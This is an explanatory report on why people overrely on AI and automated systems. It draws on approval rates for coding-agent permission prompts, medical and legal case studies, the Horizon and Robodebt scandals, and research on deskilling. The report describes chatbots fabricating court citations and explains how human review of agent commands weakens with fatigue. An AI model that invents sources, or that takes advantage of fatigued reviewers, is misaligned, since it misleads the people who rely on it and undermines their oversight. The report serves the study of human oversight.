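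Some developers were much more careful. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system. Another let agents "run wild", but only on prototypes. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to limited time rather than laziness. Their interviews show that experienced people use these shortcuts but don't measure how common they are, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers. Most of the 17 gave agents fairly small tasks, which are easier to review.

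Many developers seem to know the risk. In *Hedwig* (2026), a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, 13 named subtle bugs that pass review as a leading concern. But 11 preferred the agent to check in only at key milestones, and two only when something risky or unexpected happened.

### Do people read what they approve?

Many coding agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of these prompts. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, had earlier attributed a figure of 93 per cent to Anthropic's data. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

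An approval rate cannot show how often people approve commands without reading them. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If 99 per cent of commands were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent of them, which is more than real users do. The same problem applies to the engineers who each agreed with the AI about 87 valves.

A test with commands known to be dangerous is much better evidence. According to Hyrax, a software site that summarises Anthropic's data, human testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. They blocked about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, and its rate stayed steady through the session. The later commands were therefore probably no harder to recognise, so fatigue is a plausible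 explanation for the testers' decline. But Anthropic used these results to argue for letting its software make such approvals, so an independent test would be valuable.

The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposed. They clearly do not approve everything, although some rejections may reflect a change of mind rather than an error in the plan. Spending more effort on reviewing a plan makes sense because one decision can cover hundreds of commands, but the review is an effective check only if the agent then follows the plan.

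### How often do people reject good advice?

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which access to a language model made little difference to the scores of 50 US doctors. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, their median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent with conventional resources alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The model on its own scored 16 points higher than the doctors who used conventional resources. Doctors who copied its answers would probably have done much better, unless the researchers were better than the doctors at asking it questions.

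People in the first Wharton experiment also missed out on good advice. When the chatbot would have given the right answer, 29 per cent of final answers were still wrong. Most of these errors came from people who had not consulted it. People consulted the chatbot on 54 per cent of these questions and overrode it 7 per cent of the time when they did, so overriding accounted for about 4 per cent of all answers to these questions.

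Access to the chatbot raised people's accuracy by 25.2 points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by 14.3 when the chatbot was wrong. If people had behaved the same way at any level of AI accuracy, access would have helped on average as long as the chatbot was right more than about 36 per cent of the time (14.3/(25.2 + 14.3)). People can therefore overrely on a system and still benefit from it, at least if all errors are equally serious.

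Results from real clinics may also differ from those in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes written by doctors with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, and they showed no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment. This is good evidence that the doctors were not copying the chatbot wholesale, but it does not show what they did when the chatbot was wrong, because similar notes could contain the same rare errors.

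### Do these results apply to newer models?

The Wharton experiments and the Pakistani trial both used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Developers have since released far more capable models, but the results remain relevant because the researchers planted the errors themselves. The experiments tested how people respond to a wrong answer in confident prose, and newer models write at least as fluently.

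A follow-up trial used a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted errors in three of six cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that doctors who saw a reliability rating for each recommendation scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations. The confidence interval is wide, from 1.4 to 13.9 points, but the result suggests that doctors without the ratings still missed errors they could have caught, even though all 72 participants had trained in using AI.

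The rate at which people encountered wrong answers in these experiments does not carry over to current systems. About half of the chatbot's answers in the Wharton experiments were wrong, and a current model would probably solve nearly all of those puzzles. Suppose an older system is wrong in 20 of 100 decisions and people accept 60 per cent of its errors, so they act on 12 wrong answers. If a newer system is wrong in 5 of 100 and people trust it enough to accept 90 per cent of its errors, they act on 4.5 wrong answers. The damage falls even though people accept a larger share of the errors. Heavier use could cancel that gain, as in the example of the review agency whose applications tripled.

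The errors that remain may also be harder to find. Participants could check a bat-and-ball puzzle in seconds, and doctors could compare a recommendation with the facts of the case. The engineers in the fictional city have no similar way to check their maintenance schedule. They would probably accept a larger share of its errors than the people in these experiments did, though less of that would count as overreliance.

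## Why does reliance continue after results go wrong?

People sometimes stop using a system after it fails. In a well-known series of experiments, participants gave up on an algorithm too quickly, although its predictions were better than their own. But they had just seen its mistakes and could switch to their own judgement without penalty. The UK Post Office and the Australian government faced very different conditions with the Horizon software and the Robodebt scheme, and both kept relying on these systems for years after serious warnings.

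### When do people abandon an algorithm?

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 people. In three, participants used application data to predict how well business students had done. In the other two, they predicted how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made predictions from the same data.

Most of the experiments randomly assigned participants to see how the model's forecasts compared with the true results, how a person's forecasts (usually their own) compared, both, or neither. Participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or the person's would determine their bonus.

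The model forecast more accurately than people every time. People's errors were 15 to 29 per cent larger than the model's in forecasts about students and 90 to 97 per cent larger in forecasts about airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Those who had seen both the model's and human forecasts were among the least likely to bet on the model, even though 83 per cent of them had watched it do better.

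The size of the effect varied between experiments. The published test statistics imply that the correlation between seeing both forecasters and rejecting the model was about 0.38 in the first experiment and 0.15 in the largest. Among people in the largest experiment who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction, 63 per cent chose the model if they had not seen it perform, and 55 per cent if they had.

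In the experiments, seeing a forecasting model's mistakes reduced people's confidence in it, but seeing a person make larger mistakes usually did not reduce their confidence in that person. High expectations of the model may have contributed. In the largest experiment, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only six correctly.

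Dietvorst and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. It is a poor safeguard against bad systems because people reacted to the mistakes they saw rather than to whether the alternative was better. Those who switched to their own forecasts generally lost money.

Later work limits the finding. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, 2020) reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Engineers who can move a few jobs around in the maintenance schedule might therefore keep a system they would otherwise reject. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because people can prefer an algorithm until they see it make mistakes.

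Nicolas Spatola's research suggests that people may also fail to notice the mistakes. Spatola (2024), in *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, compared chatbots that gave people instructions, answers, or both. His summary for policymakers, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), reports that people came to rely more on assistance that gave direct answers. This reliance made them less able to detect even obvious errors when the system later gave incorrect guidance. The summary gives no figures, so readers cannot tell from it how large the effect was.

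These results are compatible. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people the true answer after each forecast, which made the model's mistakes obvious. Spatola's participants had to notice the errors themselves. People may be quick to abandon a system when they see its mistakes, but a period of successful use can make them worse at noticing them.

### Six ways reliance can outlast failure

Suppose the fictional city's mains start to fail two years after it adopted the AI schedule. The city might keep using the schedule for any of six reasons.

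1. Nobody recognises the failure. The mains leak underground, or staff treat near misses as successes.
2. People blame a person. The city decides that a crew closed a valve too fast, and disciplines the crew.
3. People treat the failure as an exception and patch it. The vendor adds a rule for one district, then another, and nobody asks whether the bursts have the same cause.
4. No alternative remains. The city has closed its planning office, and the staff who are left have lost the skill.
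5. Those who could stop the system would bear the cost of stopping. The director who bought it would have to explain the purchase and perhaps compensate residents.
6. Competitors continue. If a private contractor goes back to slower planning, it loses bids to contractors that do not.

A manager who blames the crew has not yet concluded that the system is at fault, and better evidence could change the manager's mind. The director may know that the system is at fault and keep it anyway, because of incentives that better evidence would not change.

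### Horizon: 16 years of prosecutions

The Post Office, a state-owned company, began installing Fujitsu's Horizon accounting software in its branches in 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches, and the Post Office made them repay the difference if they held less cash than Horizon recorded. Bugs in Horizon sometimes produced a shortfall when no money was missing.

Many subpostmasters paid these sums from their savings. Others signed accounts they knew were wrong so they could keep trading, which exposed them to charges of false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon data, and the Post Office brought about 700 of those prosecutions. The public inquiry chaired by Sir Wyn Williams reported in July 2025 that the scandal may have led at least 13 people to kill themselves.

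Subpostmasters could see their own branch's transactions but not the system's detailed logs. Fujitsu's engineers could see the logs and a list of known errors, and they could change a branch's accounts remotely without telling the subpostmaster. The Post Office could request the logs but often did not. Under English law, courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not, and the subpostmasters could not get that evidence.

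| Year | Warning | What the Post Office did |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | An independent expert in a court case concluded that the Horizon equipment at a branch in Cleveleys was defective. | It settled the case and kept using Horizon data against others. |
| 2006–07 | Lee Castleton, who had phoned for help dozens of times, disputed a shortfall of about £26,000 in court. | It won, and the court ordered him to pay £321,000 in costs, which bankrupted him. |
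| 2009 | *Computer Weekly* published the accounts of seven subpostmasters with unexplained losses. | It continued to insist that Horizon was reliable. |
| 2010 | Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a bug that had affected about 60 branches. | It went ahead with the trial of Seema Misra, whom the court jailed while she was pregnant. |
| 2013 | The accountants Second Sight described two bugs, and a barrister advised that a Fujitsu witness had not disclosed bugs he knew about. | It reviewed past cases but defended Horizon in public, and ended Second Sight's work in 2015. |

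At first, each failure could look isolated. If a bug caused a serious shortfall in one branch in a thousand each year, a network of 12,000 branches would have 12 such cases a year and 180 over 15 years. Each subpostmaster would know only about their own, and helpline staff told some callers that nobody else had the problem. When subpostmasters made up the shortfall, the accounts balanced again, which removed the sign that anything was wrong.

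Blaming people also protected the system's reputation. Investigators who assumed that Horizon was right treated a shortfall as evidence of theft or carelessness, so they took more shortfalls as a sign of more dishonest subpostmasters. Meanwhile, Fujitsu fixed bugs one at a time.

But ignorance explains only part of the period. In August 2010, Rod Ismay, a Post Office manager, wrote an internal review that defended Horizon and argued against an independent investigation. He warned that if the Post Office seemed to doubt its own system, it would have to halt its prosecutions and might face questions about past convictions. This is unusually direct evidence that people weighed the consequences of stopping. Williams's inquiry later found that senior staff knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors, while the Post Office maintained that its data was always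 accurate.

Former subpostmaster Alan Bates and 554 other claimants sued the Post Office, and in December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that the original version of Horizon, in use until 2010, was not remotely robust. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. In May 2024, after a television drama caused public outrage, Parliament passed a law that quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

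A later version of Horizon was still running in branches in 2025 because the Post Office's project to replace it was years late. The lack of a replacement can explain why the Post Office kept using the software, but not why it kept prosecuting people. It could have used Horizon for daily accounts and still investigated each disputed shortfall.

### Robodebt: an average that anyone could check

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments. It began in 2015 and became largely automatic in 2016. The government compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the figures did not match and the person could not explain why, it divided the annual figure by 26 and assumed they had earned the same amount every fortnight.

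Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her annual income was A$26,000, so the average was A$1,000 a fortnight. She had truthfully reported no income while she was on benefits, but the calculation assumed that she had hidden A$1,000 in each of those 13 fortnights. If every dollar of income reduced her benefit by 50 cents, she would get a false debt of

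13 × A$1,000 × 0.5 = A$6,500.

Before Robodebt, staff asked employers for the missing details. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes payslips from several years earlier. Officials could easily inspect the method, but recipients often could not tell from their letters how the government had calculated the debt.

In late 2014, before the scheme started, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised officials that averaging did not fit the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 left this out. By January 2017, large numbers of recipients were publicly disputing their debts. That April, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, criticised the scheme's letters and procedures but did not call the scheme unlawful. The royal commission into Robodebt later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman.

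From March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. Other recipients could not easily learn of the rulings because the tribunal did not publish them. In August 2018, the law firm Clayton Utz gave the department draft advice that also found the method unlawful, but the department never had it finalised.

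Robodebt ended because legal aid lawyers took two cases to the Federal Court. In the first, the government cancelled Madeleine Masterton's debt before the court could rule on the method. In September 2019, the Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone could not support a debt. The government stopped relying on it in November, five years after its own lawyers first warned against it. Days later, it conceded the second case, brought by Deanna Amato. In 2021, a Federal Court judge put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people.

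The government's measure of success helped to hide the failure. It counted repayments of false debts as money recovered, so people who paid because they had given up or lost their payslips made the scheme look more successful. If someone challenged a debt, officials could cancel that one debt without changing the method.

The royal commission, under Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal. It described officials avoiding or withholding legal advice, so ignorance alone does not explain why the scheme continued. The 2015 budget had counted on more than A$1 billion in savings, and ministers and senior officials would have had to explain the loss if they stopped the scheme. Staff could have replaced it by going back to asking employers.

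### What do these cases say about AI?

Horizon was conventional accounting software, and Robodebt's central error was a division by 26. Neither was a modern AI system, and neither learned its rules from data or searched through plans for the highest score. Experts could find the faults once they had access, so these cases cannot show how long people would rely on a system whose faults even its makers could not trace.

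Both organisations also had unusual power. The Post Office could prosecute the people who complained, and the Australian government could take money from benefits and tax refunds. Customers of a faulty chatbot, by contrast, can often stop using it. The two cases are famous because reliance lasted so long and did so much harm, so they can't be used to estimate how often reliance continues after results go wrong.

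The organisational lesson applies better to AI. In both cases, people kept relying on the system even though someone could check it, which suggests that making an AI system's workings readable would not be enough to stop people from relying on it after it fails. If its workings are unreadable, critics would find it harder to prove a fault, and managers could more easily treat each failure as a coincidence. If the system were updated monthly, the vendor could also always claim that the new version had fixed the problem.

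### Why do lawyers still file invented citations?

Chatbots sometimes invent court decisions, or quotations from real ones. Lawyers can easily check for these hallucinations by looking up the case, but many still don't.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, two lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions, they at first stood by the citations and submitted copies of the cases, which ChatGPT had also invented. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty. The story spread around the world, and the programmer Simon Willison hoped it would "inoculate" other lawyers. Two years later, Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, called that assumption naive.

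Damien Charlotin's database listed 1,455 cases in May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. About 59 per cent of the US entries involve people who represented themselves. Vaquill counted 4 US entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 so far in 2026. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 over a brief with 16 fabricated quotations. Elrod (2026) wrote for the court that the problem was "getting worse—not better".

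These are counts of detected cases, so they do not measure how careful lawyers are. The number can rise just because more lawyers use AI, and courts may also be looking harder for these mistakes. The figures do show that publicity has not ended the problem, but a lawyer who reads about someone else's mistake has not seen the chatbot fail in their own work. Most of the cases could come from lawyers making this mistake for the first time.

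Repeat cases are stronger evidence that reliance continues after results go wrong. The National Law Review's *Don't Let Your Lawyer's AI Problem Become Yours* (2026) describes a lawyer at one of the largest US firms who filed motions with fabricated quotations. After the court ruled against her, she filed a motion to reconsider that contained even more invented citations. Her firm paid over $55,000 towards the other side's legal costs. In another case, a lawyer kept filing false citations after several warnings and included more in his explanation to the court. The judge ended the case with a default judgment against his client.

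The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a smaller example of patching. A law clerk in Louisiana found invented quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them, then filed the new version without reading it. The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations in it.

Even firms with formal checks can make this mistake. In April 2026, the US law firm Sullivan & Cromwell wrote to a New York bankruptcy judge, admitting that a motion it had filed on 9 April in *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited* contained AI hallucinations and other errors (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). Legal Cheek (2026) reports that the opposing lawyers found the errors, which included a case that did not exist. The firm had policies and training on the use of AI, but staff did not follow them. Mukunda (2026) adds that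 a second review also failed.

The penalties may be too small to change behaviour. Vaquill found a median of $3,000 among US cases that involved a lawyer and had a dollar figure attached. Suppose a lawyer bills $300 an hour and needs three hours to check a brief, so skipping the check saves $900. If a $3,000 fine were the only risk, checking would save money only if the chance of a fine was above 30 per cent. But the real risks are greater. A federal prosecutor with thirty years' experience resigned in March 2026 over a brief with fabricated quotations. Many of the lawyers in these cases probably expected the citations to be right, as the lawyer in Louisiana did.

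Continuing to use AI after an error can also be sensible, if the user changes how they use it. Charlotin told Ochsner, in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, that he has had to work around hallucinations in his own work and still finds the efficiency gain worthwhile. A lawyer can respond to the failure without giving up the chatbot by reading every case it cites.

Lawyers also compete for clients, which may keep them using AI, but competition is a weak reason not to look up a citation when that takes so little effort. Competition could matter more where nobody can check the plan. Suppose an AI planner saves a water contractor $100,000 a year and causes failures that cost the contractor $40,000 and local residents $90,000. The contractor gains $60,000, but the total effect is a $30,000 loss. A rival that stopped using the planner would have to charge $60,000 more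 to earn the same profit. We can't test this explanation with Horizon or Robodebt, because neither the Post Office nor the Australian government had a competitor that was using the same kind of system. Of the six ways, this one has the least support from these cases.

### Who takes the blame?

In a 2019 paper quoted by The Straits Times, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish described a "moral crumple zone", in which a human operator "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities when the overall system malfunctions." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the operator, who may have had little control over what happened, takes the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

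Subpostmasters fit this description closely. They had to use Horizon, could not inspect it, and took the legal blame for its errors. Robodebt recipients suffered in a similar way but fit it less well, because they did not operate the system. Lawyers who file invented citations fit it least, because they chose the chatbot and could have looked up the cases.

Blaming an operator also distorts the evidence about the system. When the city blames its crews for a failure, that failure doesn't appear in the AI schedule's record, just as an unnoticed one wouldn't, so managers who look at the record may reasonably keep using the schedule. Crews who are blamed also have a reason to hide the next problem.

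Some failures are the operator's fault, and treating every blamed operator as a crumple zone would excuse the careless ones. To tell the difference, investigators can ask whether the operator could have detected the error with the time, information and authority they had. An engineer could not have done so if the city allowed only five minutes to approve a thousand jobs.

### What makes people stop?

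Users can also abandon a system within days. In 2020, the UK government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic, and England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to set A-level grades. The algorithm lowered almost 40 per cent of the grades teachers had submitted. Students received their results on 13 August and protested. On 17 August, the government and Ofqual switched to the teachers' grades.

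| System | Who could see that something was wrong | Available alternative | How long reliance lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-level algorithm | Students and schools across England, on the same day | Teachers' grades | 4 days after the results |
| Robodebt averaging | Officials, and each recipient separately | Asking employers for records | About 5 years after the first legal warning |
| Horizon prosecutions | Fujitsu and some Post Office staff, and each subpostmaster separately | Investigating each shortfall | About 11 years after the Cleveleys expert's report |
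| Unchecked legal citations | Judges and opposing lawyers | Looking up the cases | Still continuing more than 3 years after *Mata* |

An alternative existed in all four cases, so having one is not enough to end reliance. The A-level students had two further advantages. They could compare their grades with their teachers' predictions, and so many of them complained at once that nobody could dismiss them as isolated cases. Ministers also stood to lose more politically by keeping the algorithm than by dropping it. For the Post Office and the Australian government, stopping meant reopening years of past decisions, and every new conviction or debt gave them more to reopen.

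An organisation can abandon a system most easily early on, before the system has harmed many people and before managers have staked their reputations on it. But that is also when the organisation has the least evidence of failure. If a plan's effects take years to appear, as with the city's maintenance schedule, clear evidence may arrive only when the plan has become very hard to stop.

The city would probably abandon the schedule it bought quickly if mains burst in several districts in the same week, the old schedule was still on file, and a new director had no part in the purchase. Abandoning it over slow leaks would be much harder, because residents would notice them one street at a time, crews could take the blame for each repair, and the director who had promised savings would decide whether to investigate.

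## How do people lose the skill to check AI decisions?

When a system fails, someone must be able to see what is wrong with its plans. The fictional water utility could lose that ability in three ways. An engineer who once planned maintenance by hand may forget how after years of approving the AI's schedules. A new engineer may never learn, because the AI has done the planning since she arrived. Or the city may let its planners retire without hiring anyone who has their skill. The engineer who forgot may need only a refresher course, but the new engineer needs years of training, and the city may have nobody to train her once its planners have retired.

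### Did AI make doctors worse at colonoscopy?

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for and removes adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI in late 2021, then switched it on for some days and off for others. In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 per cent). In the three months after, they found them in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without AI (22.4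 per cent). The detection rate fell at all four centres, and the overall fall was 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Examinations at the centres rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022 and the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests a heavier workload could have left doctors rushed or tired. He also questions whether such experienced doctors could lose real skill in three months.

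Patients in the later period were also slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a clear fall in adenoma detection. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, expects that some differences between the patients remained. She also notes that the study had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find.

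The two centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls. This could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That would explain why rates fell most at the best centres, but it doesn't explain as easily why they fell at all four.

The results with AI switched on also raise doubts. In the later period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of AI-assisted examinations, compared with 28.4 per cent earlier without AI. The difference could be due to chance. But if AI helps doctors find adenomas, as most trials suggest, something else about those months may have lowered detection both with and without it. The doctors may also have become less attentive in all examinations.

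Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that reliance on AI made them "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they worked without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI. A doctor who looks less carefully is complacent, but she may still recognise every adenoma she looks at.

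### Did the effect last after doctors stopped using AI?

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that does not require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma.

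| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was clearly worse after using AI than before. Among the experienced doctors, three found polyps less often than before and three more often.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that when researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. This could reconcile the two studies if the effect fades once doctors stop using AI, which would fit a change in attention better than a loss of skill. But AI had not helped the experienced Norwegian doctors in the first place, so they may never have relied on it much.

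The Norwegian result is also uncertain. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent. The less experienced doctors had an average of 17 more months of practice by the last phase, and that practice could have hidden a loss of skill. Some of them did fewer than 30 examinations in that phase. The study had no comparison group that worked without AI throughout.

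A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, summarised by Pedersen and colleagues, also found no decline in unaided detection after doctors began using AI. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result a "reassuring signal", though what doctors ordinarily learned over the three years could have hidden a loss here too. *Augmentation or erosion?* classes the Polish finding as a "signal", its term for evidence from a single study or from a design open to other explanations. The colonoscopy studies therefore give some reason to think that doctors perform worse without AI while they are getting used to having it, but little reason yet to think that they lose the skill permanently.

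### Which skills do pilots lose?

In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues reported an experiment in which 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand and read the instruments in the right order, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking their position without a map display, deciding what to do next, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

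The skills that seemed weakest are therefore the ones a pilot needs to check a machine. A pilot who lands smoothly by hand may seem to have kept these skills even after they have faded. Similarly, an engineer at the water utility may still know how to replace a valve but no longer be able to tell whether it makes sense to replace it now.

The experiment had only 16 pilots and no record of how well they had performed years earlier, so it cannot show how much skill they had lost. Other research supports the general pattern. Gan and Gan cite a 1998 review which found that unused mental skills fade faster than physical ones. They also cite a 2016 study of 126 airline pilots, in which recent flying practice predicted performance on a manual landing approach better than total flying experience did. This suggests that hand control also fades and a long career does not prevent it. But the study was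 observational, and pilots who fly well by hand may choose to do it more often.

### What if people never learn the skill?

Experienced pilots and doctors learned their jobs before automation did much of the work. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who learn a task with AI may never build the knowledge they need to oversee the AI.

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested this in a randomised experiment in 2026. They asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete short tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant, but it did not clearly make them faster. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored 50 per cent on average, compared with 67 per cent for those who had worked without it. The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors in code).

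Programmers who asked the assistant to explain ideas tended to score higher than those who had it write the code. But they chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or capable to begin with.

The researchers assigned people to the two groups at random, so this experiment is better evidence of cause than the Polish study. It is also narrower, because it measured what people learned about one library in one session. Gan and Gan note that it does not estimate how a checking skill deteriorates over years. Someone who learns little on the first day might catch up after a month of using the library, or might keep delegating and never do so.

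The less experienced Norwegian doctors used AI during training and were no worse afterwards. Their AI only pointed to possible polyps, and the doctors still had to move the camera, examine each spot and decide what to do. The programmers, by contrast, could have the assistant write the whole solution. AI may interfere less with learning when it leaves people most of the work, though these two studies differ in too many ways to test that idea.

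*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months. The share who used AI every day rose from 52 to 96 per cent. Participants also solved four mathematical problems of increasing difficulty. On the easiest, 95 per cent got the right answer, compared with 48 per cent on the hardest. On the hardest, the share who believed their answer was right was about 35 percentage points higher than the share who were right. Participants were also more confident that their answers were correct than that they could prove them.

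At most, this study suggests that these participants found it hardest to check answers to the problems they were most likely to get wrong. It does not show that skills declined over six months, because accuracy was lower on harder problems, as it would be without AI. The three surveys had only 21, 36 and 23 participants, not all of them the same people, and no comparison group. Only those who had used ChatGPT on a problem rated their confidence, so the figures for belief and accuracy may also describe different people.

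### How can a whole organisation lose a skill?

Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied an accounting firm that had relied for years on software to handle its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. The software calculated how much value each asset lost over time and recorded it in the accounts. When the firm stopped using the software, it discovered that its accountants no longer understood the work well enough to do it themselves.

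The accountants had remained responsible for these accounts. In later work on the same kind of loss, the researchers described a cycle. People who relied on the software paid less attention to what it was doing, did less to maintain their own knowledge, and checked its output less carefully. As they understood less, they had more reason to rely on the software. Neither workers nor managers necessarily noticed, because the accounts kept coming out on time.

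This case study covers one firm, whose software followed conventional accounting rules. It can show how such a loss happens but not how common it is. The firm still employed accountants, which shows why a list of employees is poor evidence of an organisation's skills.

Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, cites this research to argue that removing an AI system does not bring back the human ability it replaced. The organisation may lack skilled staff, and those it has may lack confidence in their judgement. Much of what they once knew may never have been written down. Frimpong also considers Amazon's experimental recruiting tool, which the company abandoned after finding that it was biased against women. No independent account shows whether the tool changed how Amazon's recruiters judged applicants afterwards. Organisations rarely publish what happens to their staff's skills after they drop a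 system, so it is unclear how common cases like the accounting firm's are.

### Why would a careful manager let skills fade?

The accounting firm seems to have lost its expertise without noticing. In Gan and Gan's mathematical model, managers foresee the loss and accept it. The model follows an organisation's verification capacity from one period to the next:

next capacity = q × current capacity + new capacity.

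Here q is the share of capacity that survives, and new capacity comes from practice and training that have started to take effect. When experts leave, q falls, and hiring experienced people adds new capacity.

In Gan and Gan's example, q is 0.85, so 15 per cent of capacity disappears each period. If practice and training add 0.77 units a period, capacity settles at about 5.1, where the loss (0.15 × 5.1) equals the gain. If they add only 0.07, it settles at about 0.5.

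The next step is to work out how much that capacity helps. The organisation can draw on basic evidence that anyone could use (0.25 units), human capacity (K) and an automated checker (C). The chance of detecting an error is

Φ(√(0.25 + K + C) − 1.645),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The number 1.645 sets the rate of false alarms at 5 per cent. The table uses this formula to show what happens if human capacity rises from 1 to 2.

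| Checker | Errors detected when K = 1 | Errors detected when K = 2 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, because it has failed | 29.9% | 44.2% | 14.3 |
| Weaker checker (C = 2.25) | 58.9% | 68.3% | 9.4 |
| Best checker (C = 16) | 99.4% | 99.6% | 0.2 |

Human skill is most valuable when the checker has failed, but a working checker has only a 3 per cent chance of being out of action in the next period. Given that chance, an extra unit of skill raises expected detection in the next period by about 9.5 points with the weaker checker but only 0.6 with the best one. Staff get less done when they practise by doing the work by hand, and the loss is the same with either checker. A manager who knows these figures will therefore schedule much less practice after buying the best checker.

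Gan and Gan calculated what an organisation would do if it minimised its total cost, including all the harm from missed errors. They then simulated a failure after the checker had worked for a long time.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Human capacity | Detection while the checker works | Detection when it first fails | Detection 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
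| Middle | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

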